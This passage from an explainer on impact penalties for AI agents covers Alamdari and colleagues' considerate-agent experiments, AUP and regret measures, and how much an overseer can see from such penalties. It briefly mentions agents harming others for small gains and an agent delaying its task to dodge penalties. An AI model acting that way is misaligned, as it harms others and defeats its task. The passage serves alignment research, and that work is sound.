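If the goals in the five-option example belonged to other people, and the values measured what those people could achieve, B would help one group and harm another. Whether B raised their expected value overall would depend on how likely each goal was. The designer could try to estimate these probabilities by observing people, which is easier to justify than inventing weights.

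The agent can also count only the worst-off value function, or count reductions from the starting state but not improvements. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doll that several agents want to play with. An agent that maximizes expected value leaves the doll near most of the others, one that considers the worst case leaves it where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible, and one that counts only reductions leaves the doll where it was.

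In another test, two agents needed the same key to enter a factory. When α₁ was 1 and α₂ was below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key, although returning it would have lost that agent only 1 point and spared the other a loss of 90. With a slightly higher α₂, it returned the key, and when α₂ was above 1, it let the other agent go first. So even a small concern for others can prevent a large loss when the helper loses little. In a version where the agents took turns, a high α₂ made the first agent carry materials that the second could have fetched with the same or a smaller loss of points.

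This method depends on realistic estimates of what others want, and Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to obtain them. Different people's rewards may also be on very different scales, and an agent might put off finishing its task to avoid the penalty for harming others. The method limits the agent's own power only when that power reduces what others can achieve.

A variant in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of the scale problem by measuring the probability that others can start the tasks they want to do. Each task is either possible or not, so its reward units don't matter, but the measure also leaves out how well anyone could do it. Designers who care about several people must also decide how to combine their interests, as in Heitzig and Potham's power scores.

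### What an overseer can see

With a fixed weighted sum, an overseer may see only a total. AUP's penalty for D is 45.1 at λ = 1, and it would be the same if 451 goals had each changed by 0.1. The largest-gain penalty would be 45 for D and at most 0.1 for the 451 small changes, and the overseer could see which goal produced it. The overseer couldn't tell from that penalty whether other goals had risen nearly as much.

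A regret calculation also shows which assumption about the weights matters most. For B, the maximum regret of 88 occurs when only goal 3 counts and D is the better choice. An overseer who knows that goal 1 matters can rule out those weights and have the agent choose again. If the maximum regret reaches zero, asking more about the weights cannot improve the choice.

Asking what the agent may change produces a list of permitted changes, which an overseer can compare with what the agent did. The list also shows which features nobody has discussed. Separate estimates for each person show who gains and who loses. For example, when the first agent keeps the factory key, its return is −24 and the other agent's is −123, but an equally weighted sum gives only the total, −147.
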